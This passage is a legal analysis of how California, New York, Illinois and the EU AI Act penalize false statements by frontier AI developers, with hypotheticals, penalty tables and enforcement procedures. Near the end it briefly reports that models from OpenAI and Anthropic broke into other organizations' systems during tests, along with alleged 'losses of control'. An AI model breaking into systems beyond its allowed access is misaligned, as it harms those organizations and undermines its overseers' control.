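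Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, a rule that California voters adopted in 2004. This is an obstacle for an advocacy group that neither bought a model nor suffered a hack. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the time was not spent on the lawsuit. The nonprofits will need evidence that they diverted staff time in this way.

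If they can get past that obstacle, groups such as the Midas Project might be able to sue under the "unlawful" limb when a developer violates its own framework. Since SB 53 reserves only its own penalty to the Attorney General, a court could let a private plaintiff seek an injunction based on the same breach. Developers would argue that this defeats the legislature's decision to leave enforcement to the Attorney General. Courts have often let private plaintiffs base such claims on statutes that gave them no right to sue, which favors the nonprofits, but no court appears to have decided the question for SB 53.

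Boone reports that by mid-November at least eight other states were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. Those cases also involve the company's safety statements, but they mostly concern harm to one user at a time, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes.

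## How do the New York and Illinois provisions differ from California's?

New York's and Illinois's bans on false statements copy California's almost word for word. They cover the same subjects, apply only to materially false statements and have the same good-faith exception. The two states' Attorneys General can sue under them from 1 January 2027. The three states differ mainly in the size of their penalties and in how an official could learn that a statement is false.

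### New York's two versions

New York enacted two different bans on false or misleading statements. Summaries often confuse them, partly because both are called the RAISE Act and occupy the same article of the General Business Law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment, S 8828 (A 9449 in the Assembly), that repealed and replaced the article.

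The first version was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a plain count was 19 March 2026. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the start to 1 January 2027, so the first version seems to have been in force for about a week. There appear to be no cases under it.

The earlier New York text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from "knowingly" making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents it required. These were mainly a safety and security protocol, similar to a frontier AI framework, test records, and reports of safety incidents. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead contains the same two bans and exception as California's law.

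| | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowledge | None to prove, subject to the good-faith exception |
| Statements covered | Those in or about the required documents | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management, or framework compliance |
| Omissions | Named in the ban | Covered only if they make a statement misleading |
| Materiality | Required for misleading statements, not false ones | Required for both |
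| Companies exposed to penalties | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Not in the act |

The amendment helped the Attorney General most by changing the state of mind she must prove. Under the first version, she would have had to show that the developer knew its statement was false or misleading, which is difficult when the person who made the statement did not run the tests. The amended ban, like California's, also covers careless claims.

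The amendment also widened the range of statements covered. The first version covered statements in official documents or "regarding" them, so it would have applied to an executive who said "We followed our safety protocol" anywhere, including in an interview. The amended ban still covers that statement. It also covers "Our model can't help anyone build a weapon," which the first version might not have covered because the statement describes the model and not a document.

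The amendments made it harder for the state to act on omissions. Suppose a developer's staff deliberately leave a failed test out of the test records that the first version required. Under that version, this would arguably have been a knowing, misleading omission in a required document, even if the company never discussed the test in public. Under the amended text, the Attorney General must point to a statement that is misleading without the missing test. The duty to summarize assessments fills only part of this gap, because it applies only when the developer releases a model.

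The amendment also removed provisions that would have provided evidence. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The Attorney General could have asked for the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Under the amended act, as under California's, developers have to keep only the text they redact.

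The amended ban is easier to violate, but the penalty for a deliberate lie is a tenth as large, and the state has fewer records to prove it with. A legislature worried mainly about careless executives would prefer the amended version. The first version was better suited to dealing with a company that knows about a danger and hides it, which seems the more serious case.

The amendments also changed which companies could face a penalty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that a definition based on revenue replaced one based on computing. The first version covered a start-up that spends $2 billion of investors' money on training but earns little. Under the amended text, that start-up is bound by the ban but exempt from the penalty, as it is in California.

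### What New York can charge

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. A court could therefore impose much less than $1 million for a first violation, contrary to Davis Wright Tremaine's description of fines "starting at $1 million".

The act does not explain when a violation is "subsequent." For ten false statements that the Attorney General proves in a single lawsuit, the maximum penalty is $28 million if every statement after the first is a subsequent violation. If a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier judgment against the company, the maximum is $10 million, the same as in California. The phrase "per subsequent violation" slightly favors the higher figure, but developers would point out that higher penalties for repeat offenders often depend on an earlier finding of guilt.

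The amended act does not provide for injunctions, but it preserves remedies under other laws. New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Under that law, conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated, so a single false report with many readers could qualify.

New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required subject, which makes false claims easier to prove. SB 53 does not require that level of detail. A framework whose promises are too vague could therefore fail to comply with New York's law. Companies are likely to publish one framework for the whole country, so New York's rule may also make claims of compliance easier to check in California.

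New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit on 17 November 2026 to lead the act's enforcement. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will provide technical expertise for investigations across her office. It will also work on chatbots and suicidal users, children's online safety, and intimate images, all of which are likely to produce more complaints than catastrophic risk.

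The act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on New York's general labor law. In September, James's office urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Without an audit, such a tip may be the most likely way for the state to learn about a false claim.

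### The Department of Financial Services and its rules

The amendment created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners. For a private company, that means anyone who holds 5% or more, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or ownership of the model passes to someone else.

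The office can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement or to correct false information in it. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing, but it does not have to sue. The false information need not be material, and there is no good-faith exception. At that rate, the charge would take nearly three years to reach $1 million.

A company that files a false disclosure statement might owe more than that. The Attorney General can seek the larger penalties when a company fails to transmit a "compliant document" that the act requires, and a statement with false ownership details is arguably not compliant. The act expressly adds the daily charge to any other penalty. None of the information in the statement concerns AI risk, but the ownership details could help officials with a case that does, by helping them work out which affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500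 million threshold and which legal entity to sue.

The office's rulemaking power could matter more than the daily charge. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this power among the main differences from SB 53. The RAISE Act mentions additional reports, information gathered after incidents, and the transmission of frameworks to the office.

Several rules would help expose false statements. If developers had to submit every version of their framework, the office would have dated copies, and a company could not easily claim that it had been following a version nobody else had seen. The office could also specify how much detail counts as "in detail," and it could require a senior executive to certify each year that the company followed its framework. The department already requires yearly certifications under its cybersecurity regulation for financial companies,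 and has fined companies that certified falsely. Under the RAISE Act, a false certificate would be a statement about framework compliance attributable to a named person.

These rules could not raise the maximum penalties or remove the good-faith exception, since both are in the statute. A developer could challenge a rule that restored a requirement the legislature had just repealed, such as the duty to keep repeatable test records. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an indoor smoking rule because a health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The office is in a stronger position than that agency was, because it has express power to consider new reporting requirements.

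The office is still small and had just made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It has since opened registration, and large developers must register by 1 January (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The act lets the department bill its costs to the large developers, so funding should be less of an obstacle than finding qualified staff. The office must consider passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General, who could compare them with the developer's public statements.

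### Which Illinois duties start in 2027?

Section 10(f) of the Illinois act contains the same two bans and the same exception. As in New York, only large frontier developers can incur penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the money goes into a fund connected to that office. Developers must also file an ownership disclosure like New York's, but they file it with the state emergency management agency and renew it every year. The agency can charge $1,000 a day for a missing statement or uncorrected false information.

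Accounts of the act differ on which duties begin in 2027 and which in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives 1 January 2027 for the disclosure statement and 1 January 2028 for the framework. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Illinois's false-statement bans, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027. The act gives no start date for them, so they follow the state's default rule, under which a bill passed before 1 June takes effect the following 1 January. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the bill as enrolled on 29 May 2026, so both chambers had passed it by then. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) also gives 2027 as the year the act takes effect, with some duties, including the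 audit, following in 2028.

Under this timetable, a large developer that falsely claims during 2027 to have followed its framework breaks Illinois law, but one that ignores its framework and says nothing does not. The defense that a developer cannot have a "frontier AI framework" under Illinois law until 2028 seems weak, because the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, whether or not Illinois required the company to write them. California already requires large developers to publish such protocols.

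### How the audit could expose a false claim

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory audit as one of the main features that set Illinois apart. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with section 10. That section contains both the duty to follow the framework and the false-statement bans, so an auditor should examine the company's statements as well as its conduct.

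Suppose a developer announces in May 2028 that it followed its framework, which requires a safety committee to approve every release. The auditor asks for the committee's minutes and finds that it never met. The audit report must describe any material deviation from section 10 and the reason for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a high-level summary and send a copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General can then compare the audit report with the May announcement.

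The developer's summary is itself a statement about compliance. If the auditor found that the committee never met and the developer summarizes the result as "minor documentation issues," the developer may have broken the ban a second time. An adverse audit also makes it much harder for the developer to rely on the good-faith exception if it later repeats the original claim.

Several features of the audit limit how much it will reveal. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The published report can be redacted,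 and the act entitles the Attorney General only to the redacted version. Seeing the rest would probably require a subpoena or a lawsuit.

The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires a developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but a company that hires one in December 2028 might not publish a report until well into 2029.

A clean audit could help a developer that made a false claim. If the auditor overlooked the fact that the committee had not met, executives could say they reasonably relied on an independent expert. That defense would fail if the executives knew about the missed meetings, because the exception also requires good faith.

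New York dropped the annual audits that an early RAISE bill required. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter published by the think tank R Street Institute, objected that such requirements would slow innovation and burden new companies most. The objection has less force against the Illinois audit, which covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue and does not delay a model's release.

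### Do auditors answer for false reports?

The Illinois act does not penalize auditors, even those who knowingly certify a false report. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, but the false-statement bans apply to frontier developers, and the penalty section applies only to large ones.

Other laws may apply. People who relied on the report and lost money could sue the auditor for fraud, but members of the public will rarely have a loss they can trace to an audit. The developer could sue for breach of contract, though it has little reason to complain about a report that is too favorable. The Attorney General might use the state's consumer fraud law, but would have to show that the audit report was a deceptive practice in trade or commerce.

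The developer bears more of the risk than the auditor. If it hires an auditor with a forbidden financial interest, it has not obtained the audit the act requires and can face a penalty. If it endorses a report it knows is false, the developer has itself made a false statement. A penalty for auditors would still have been useful, because the audit's value depends on the auditor being willing to report findings the client won't like.

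New York legislators are now considering the RAISE Act 2.0, introduced in late October 2026, which would require independent, state-licensed "frontier examiners" to assess companies' safety practices and risk assessments. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would also let the Attorney General seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, and would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. The spending test would bring well-funded companies with little revenue back under the law. Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the bill, said examiners need the same technical background as company researchers so that they can judge companies' claims critically. If the final bill allows it, the state could also revoke the license of an examiner who lied.

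### Other ways for Illinois to find out

Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims." This would make it easier to compare the scores a company reports for successive models, or to notice that it no longer lists a test, but it would not reveal invented scores.

Illinois also protects more employees than California's act does. Illinois has a similar section for "covered employees," but it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. A press officer who learns that a safety claim is untrue would therefore have explicit protection for disclosing it. The older clauses in the same section specify disclosures to government bodies, courts or supervisors, but the new clause names no recipient. The press officer could argue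 that it protects a disclosure to a journalist, although a court might hesitate to read it so broadly.

Future federal rules could weaken the Illinois act, because a developer that meets a federal standard designated by the state agency counts as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it meets that standard. New York's equivalent provision covers only incident reporting. A developer accused of making a false statement might cite the Illinois wording in its defense, but that argument should fail unless the federal standard also covers false statements.

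### One false claim in three states

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model nationwide on 1 March 2027. Its framework requires an outside security firm to try to steal the model's weights before every release. The company cancels the exercise to save two weeks, and the release manager knows this. The company then writes on its website, "We completed every step of our framework before this release."

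| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for the false claim | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for cancelling the exercise | $1 million | $3 million if it counts as a subsequent violation, otherwise $1 million | Nothing until 2028, then $3 million or $1 million as in New York |
| Detail required in the framework | Not specified | "In detail" | Not specified |
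| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| General power to make rules under the act | No | Yes | No |
| Injunction under the AI law | No | No | No |

California could seek up to $2 million for the two breaches and could use the Unfair Competition Law to ask for a correction. New York could seek up to $4 million on the reading that favors the state, and could also seek an injunction under the Executive Law. Selling the model to New York customers should satisfy that state's requirement that the model be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

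Illinois could seek $1 million for the false claim but nothing for the cancelled exercise, because it does not require developers to follow a framework until 2028. Under its consumer fraud law, the state could also seek an injunction and a separate penalty of up to $50,000, or up to $50,000 per violation if the developer intended to defraud. Illinois courts presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct elsewhere, so a developer based in San Francisco might object that it wrote and published the claim in California. The Attorney General would reply that the developer made the statement to Illinois readers and sold them the model.

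The combined maximum penalty for the 2027 release is $7 million. For the same conduct in March 2028, it would be $10 million, because Illinois could then penalize both breaches. The $10 million figure is 2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion. New York's December 2025 text alone would arguably have allowed $40 million.

None of the three acts bars a state from seeking a penalty after another state has obtained one. A company that had already paid a penalty in one state could ask a judge in another to treat the violation as less severe, but the judge would not have to agree.

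A lack of evidence is likely to be a bigger constraint than the maximum penalties. In 2027, all three states would probably learn of the cancelled exercise only if an employee revealed it. If the release were in 2028, an Illinois auditor might discover the cancellation, but an audit that begins in 2028 may never cover a 2027 release. Evidence held by one state could also help the others. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If the company had admitted the cancellation in a confidential filing to New York, officials in California and Illinois could then learn that its website was wrong.

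## What does the EU AI Act punish, and who can impose the fine?

The EU's AI Act has no general ban on false public statements about AI risk. A developer whose false website claim would breach the laws of California, New York and Illinois might not be fined under the AI Act, because the act's false-statement provisions mainly cover what companies tell officials.

Two provisions in the act's original text set fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Article 99(5) mostly concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that ranks job applicants. It penalizes giving such information to a national competent authority or to a notified body, an organization authorized to check that certain high-risk systems meet EU rules. Article 101(1)(b) concerns general-purpose AI models, so it poses the greater risk to frontier developers. Only the European Commission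 can impose a fine under it.

| | Article 99(5) | Article 101(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | National competent authorities and notified bodies | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Who pays | Whoever supplied the information | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| State of mind | None stated | Intention or negligence |
| Must the information answer a request? | Yes | Unclear |
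| Maximum fine | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| Lower cap for small companies | Yes | No |
| Who imposes the fine | National authorities or courts | European Commission |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the current text for models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives Article 99 with its 2026 amendments. Neither article requires the falsehood to be material or has a good-faith exception like the one in the state laws. Both also cover incomplete information, so if an official asks for a list of security incidents and the company leaves out the worst one, it can be fined for the omission alone.

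### How large can a fine be?

The percentage of turnover, rather than the fixed sum, determines the maximum fine once a company's turnover exceeds €750 million under Article 99(5) or €500 million under Article 101. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €200 million for misleading a national authority and up to €600 million for misleading the Commission.

Article 99(5) refers to the turnover of an "undertaking," which in EU law usually means the whole corporate group. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, so a subsidiary that provides a model might argue that its parent's revenue does not count.

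Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, at the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is *lower*. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could therefore owe at most €200,000 under Article 99(5). In 2026, legislators extended this rule to "small mid-caps," which are companies with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a financial limit.

Article 101 has no such rule. If the same start-up provides a general-purpose model, its maximum fine is €15 million, which is three-quarters of its annual turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum. Still, small model developers face a penalty in the EU that the American state laws exempt them from.

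When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made to it or in a code of practice. Article 99(7) gives national authorities a longer list of factors, including the number of people affected, the company's size and cooperation, any financial gain, and whether the company reported the problem itself. A company that finds a mistake in its reply and corrects it the next day would have a good argument for leniency under either article.

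The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes under Article 101.

### Does the company have to be at fault?

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. An employee who copies a test score from an outdated spreadsheet into a reply is negligent if an ordinary check would have caught the mistake. If the score is wrong because of a hidden fault in the testing software that careful staff could not have noticed, the Commission cannot fine the company for the incorrect reply. The states' good-faith exception leads to a similar result, but a developer in California probably has to prove its own good faith, whereas under Article 101 the Commission has to establish fault.

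A court may require intent or negligence for a fine under Article 99(5), even though the provision does not mention fault and so appears to penalize innocent mistakes too. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that authorities could fine a company under the EU's data protection law only for an intentional or negligent infringement. That law's fining rules also set no explicit fault requirement but listed intention and negligence among the factors for setting a fine. Article 99(7) of the AI Act lists them too, so a company would have a strong argument that the same rule applies.

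The judgment also helps regulators, because the Court held that a company can be at fault even if its management knew nothing about the infringement. If the same rule applied to the AI Act, a careless answer from a junior compliance officer could put the company at fault.

### How a request for information works

Article 91 lets the Commission question model providers. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* reproduces it with the act's other supervision rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the fining power. Together they set the following sequence.

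1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. It can skip this step.
2. The Commission sends the request. It can ask for the documentation that the act requires providers to draw up, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance.
3. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
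4. The provider replies through people with legal authority to represent it, or through its lawyers.
5. If the replies are not enough to assess compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
6. If the Commission is considering a fine, it can open formal proceedings. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response, which may not exceed 50 pages without annexes.

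The Commission can ask questions or test a model without first opening formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It has five years from the false reply to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a new request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total can't exceed ten years plus any time a court case takes.

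Whether the Commission can prove that an answer was false will often depend on how precise its question was. A company can answer "How do you monitor your models?" with a page of reassuring generalities. A false answer to "On which days in July did your monitoring software stop running?" is much riskier, because the company's logs can disprove it. The Commission could also ask for the logs themselves.

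A provider remains fully responsible for what its lawyers write. Suppose a provider's engineers tell its law firm about four incidents, and the firm mentions only three in the reply. The provider can be fined, although it might be able to sue the firm afterwards. It could also be fined if the engineers had hidden the fourth incident from the lawyers, because the reply would still be the provider's own.

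Companies have some right to stay silent. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents but could not force a company to admit that it had broken the law. A model provider could probably rely on the same principle to decline a question such as "Did you fail to assess this risk?", but it could not use the principle to justify a false answer.

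The first requests under Article 91 were titled "Simple request for information," according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Elsewhere in EU law, a company can usually ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be incorrect or misleading. Article 91 has no separate rule for simple requests. It says that the provider "shall" supply the information, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply. A provider that ignored one of these letters might argue that the title made a reply seem voluntary, but that argument would not help a provider that replied falsely.

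#### Testing the answer

Article 92 lets the Commission check some answers without relying on the provider's records. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission's evaluators can demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what they were testing.

Suppose a developer tells the Commission that its safeguards block 98% of requests for help with weapons. Evaluators could send the model several thousand such requests and count the refusals. If they measured 70%, the developer would have to explain the difference. It might be able to, because the result depends heavily on how the evaluators word their requests, and the developer may have changed the safeguards since replying. The Commission would then need the developer's original test results to prove that the 98%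 figure was wrong when the developer reported it.

The Commission cannot test a model to verify claims about past events, such as a claim that a safety committee met in May.

### False statements that nobody asked for

Article 99(5) covers only information that a company gives "in reply to a request." If a company writes to a national authority on its own initiative and lies, it does not breach this provision.

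Article 101(1)(b) is harder to interpret. It allows a fine if a provider fails to comply with a request under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information," but it doesn't specify whether that information must be in reply to a request. A provider would argue that it must. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article supports this reading because it refers to providers that do not properly provide "requested" information. However, legislators included "in reply to a request" in Article 99(5) and left it out of Article 101, which suggests that they meant the second half of the sentence to apply even without a request. The Commission would therefore have the better textual argument for fining a provider over unrequested information, but courts tend to resolve doubts about penalties in favor of the accused.

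The answer affects, for example, whether the Commission can fine a provider for lying in its response to preliminary findings. The implementing regulation requires this response to be correct, complete and not misleading, but sets no fine of its own. The Commission could therefore fine the provider only under the broader reading, unless it had asked for the same facts under Article 91.

In many other cases the Commission can avoid the problem, because an unprompted false statement also breaches a separate duty under the act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 101(1)(a) allows the same 3% fine for that breach.

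- **Incident notices.** Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A notice that describes a break-in as a brief network fault leaves out the relevant information, so the provider has not fulfilled the duty.
- **Technical documentation.** Article 53 requires most providers to keep up-to-date documentation of how they trained and tested a model, including the computing power they used. If the documentation gives a tenth of the true figure, it does not contain what the act requires.
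- **Information for customers.** Companies that build products on a model must receive information that gives them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. A provider that hides a known limitation from them breaches Article 53.
- **The training summary.** Providers must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This is one of the few cases in which the act's rules on models could reach a false public statement directly.

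The clearest gap in the AI Act is that it may not punish a false system card. The act does not require model providers to publish one, so a provider that tested its model properly, kept accurate internal documentation and sent accurate reports to the AI Office could exaggerate the model's safety to the public without breaching the act. EU consumer law might apply if the claim misled people who buy the product.

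The AI Office can partly close this gap by asking about the system card. Suppose a developer writes in its card that an outside laboratory tested the model for three weeks, when the laboratory had only two days. The AI Office uses Article 91 to request the laboratory's contract and testing dates. If the developer repeats the false claim in its reply, it risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. If it tells the truth, it avoids that fine, and the act still does not penalize the original lie. But the AI Office has learned that the card is wrong, and it can ask whether two days of testing were enough to meet Article 55.

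The gap is temporarily wider for AI systems. A provider that gives a false description of a high-risk system may breach its duties under the Act, for which Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. But the main duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest. Once they do, the maximum fine under Article 99 for breaching such a duty will be at least twice the maximum for lying to a national authority about the breach.

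### The code of practice as a source of checkable claims

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of that detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

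Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety and security framework and send the AI Office a Model Report when they release a model with systemic risk. In it, the developer explains which risks it examined, how it tested for them, what role outside evaluators had and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code also sets deadlines for first reports on serious incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

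An official can check many of the claims in these documents. If a Model Report names a test, a date and a score, the AI Office can compare those details with the developer's records. It can also compare the report with the system card the developer published for the same model, and any contradiction between the two would be a good subject for an Article 91 request.

The code has limited legal force, however. Article 101 does not list a breach of the code as a reason for a fine. Signatories may rely on the code to show that they comply with the act, but the European Parliament and the Council stated in a 2026 amendment that following a code does not create a presumption of compliance. A false Model Report is also not a reply to a request unless the AI Office asked for it. If the office did not ask, then to impose a fine the Commission would have to use the broader reading of Article 101(1)(b)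 or show that the false report concealed a breach of Article 55.

The Commission still has to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. This probably reduces the fine for an honest signatory that made a mistake. The act does not specify how these commitments affect the fine for a signatory that used a report under the code to mislead the AI Office.

In an open letter to EU leaders, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The evaluation powers in Article 92 should help officials check test results. Verifying computing power would probably require records from the data centers where the developer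 trained the model.

### What changed in July 2026

The AI Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added a third way to be fined for false information.

The AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models behind it. The office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions are some sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, which national authorities supervise.

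If a company gives the AI Office false information about such a system in reply to a request, the new Article 75c applies the fines in Article 99(5). The same developer could therefore be fined up to 3% of turnover for giving the office a false answer about its model, but only up to 1% for a false answer about its chatbot. Officials who want the higher fine have a reason to ask about the model whenever the facts allow it.

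The Omnibus also distinguishes between two kinds of request for information about AI systems. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the information must be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office requests the information by formal decision, the company must answer, and the answer must also be complete. The rules are not entirely consistent, because Article 75c makes incomplete replies punishable without distinguishing between the two kinds of request. A company that voluntarily answered half of a simple request would argue that it had no duty to answer the rest.

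The AI Office's new inspection powers may be the most useful change for proving that a statement was false. When the office investigates a system, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also order the company to keep all the data needed for the investigation. The act gives it no comparable inspection power over models. The office may use information from these inspections only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include the rules on models. Records found while investigating a chatbot might therefore show that an earlier answer about the underlying model was false. A developer would object that the office was getting around the limits on its powers over models, and many of the relevant records are in California, not the EU.

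The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to make a company answer a formal request about a system, or correct an answer it gave during an inspection. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for calculating them, but does not give the Commission power to impose them on model providers.

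### Are national authorities ready?

Article 99(5) depends on the 27 member states, which had to name their authorities and lay down rules on penalties by 2 August 2025. Many were late. According to a European Parliament briefing, by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission about their single contact point for AI supervision. The European Parliament and the Council gave the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

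A few states moved early. Denmark's supervision law took effect on the August 2025 deadline, and Finland's on 1 January 2026. Italy named its national cybersecurity agency and its digital agency as AI authorities in September 2025, but left much of the detail on penalties to later decrees.

The number of contact points is only a rough guide to readiness, because a state can name an authority before it passes a penalty law. That authority could send a company questions but might have no legal basis for fining it over a false answer. A company operating in several countries could therefore give two authorities the same misleading reply and be fined by only one.

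This matters less for now than it might seem. National authorities can ask about banned uses of AI, such as certain kinds of manipulation, and about newer duties such as labeling deepfakes. When the high-risk rules begin, these authorities will have many more reasons to question companies, and notified bodies will have more to do. Existing product-safety bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

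Unlike the auditors in Illinois, notified bodies can themselves be fined if they breach their duties, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### What has the Commission done so far?

The Commission's first requests, in August 2026, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on others' models, and it could learn of a false reply through any of them.

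Public pressure grew after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information about the incidents. The AI Office had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Article 101(1)(b) clearly covers a false reply to a formal request, but it covers a misleading volunteered document only on the broader reading.

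Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The number of incidents is the easiest answer to check. If OpenAI gave the Commission a much lower figure than the 80-plus losses of control it allegedly admitted to California, it would need to explain the difference, which might arise because the two authorities defined an incident differently.

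The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 101 or publicly accused a provider of giving a false reply.

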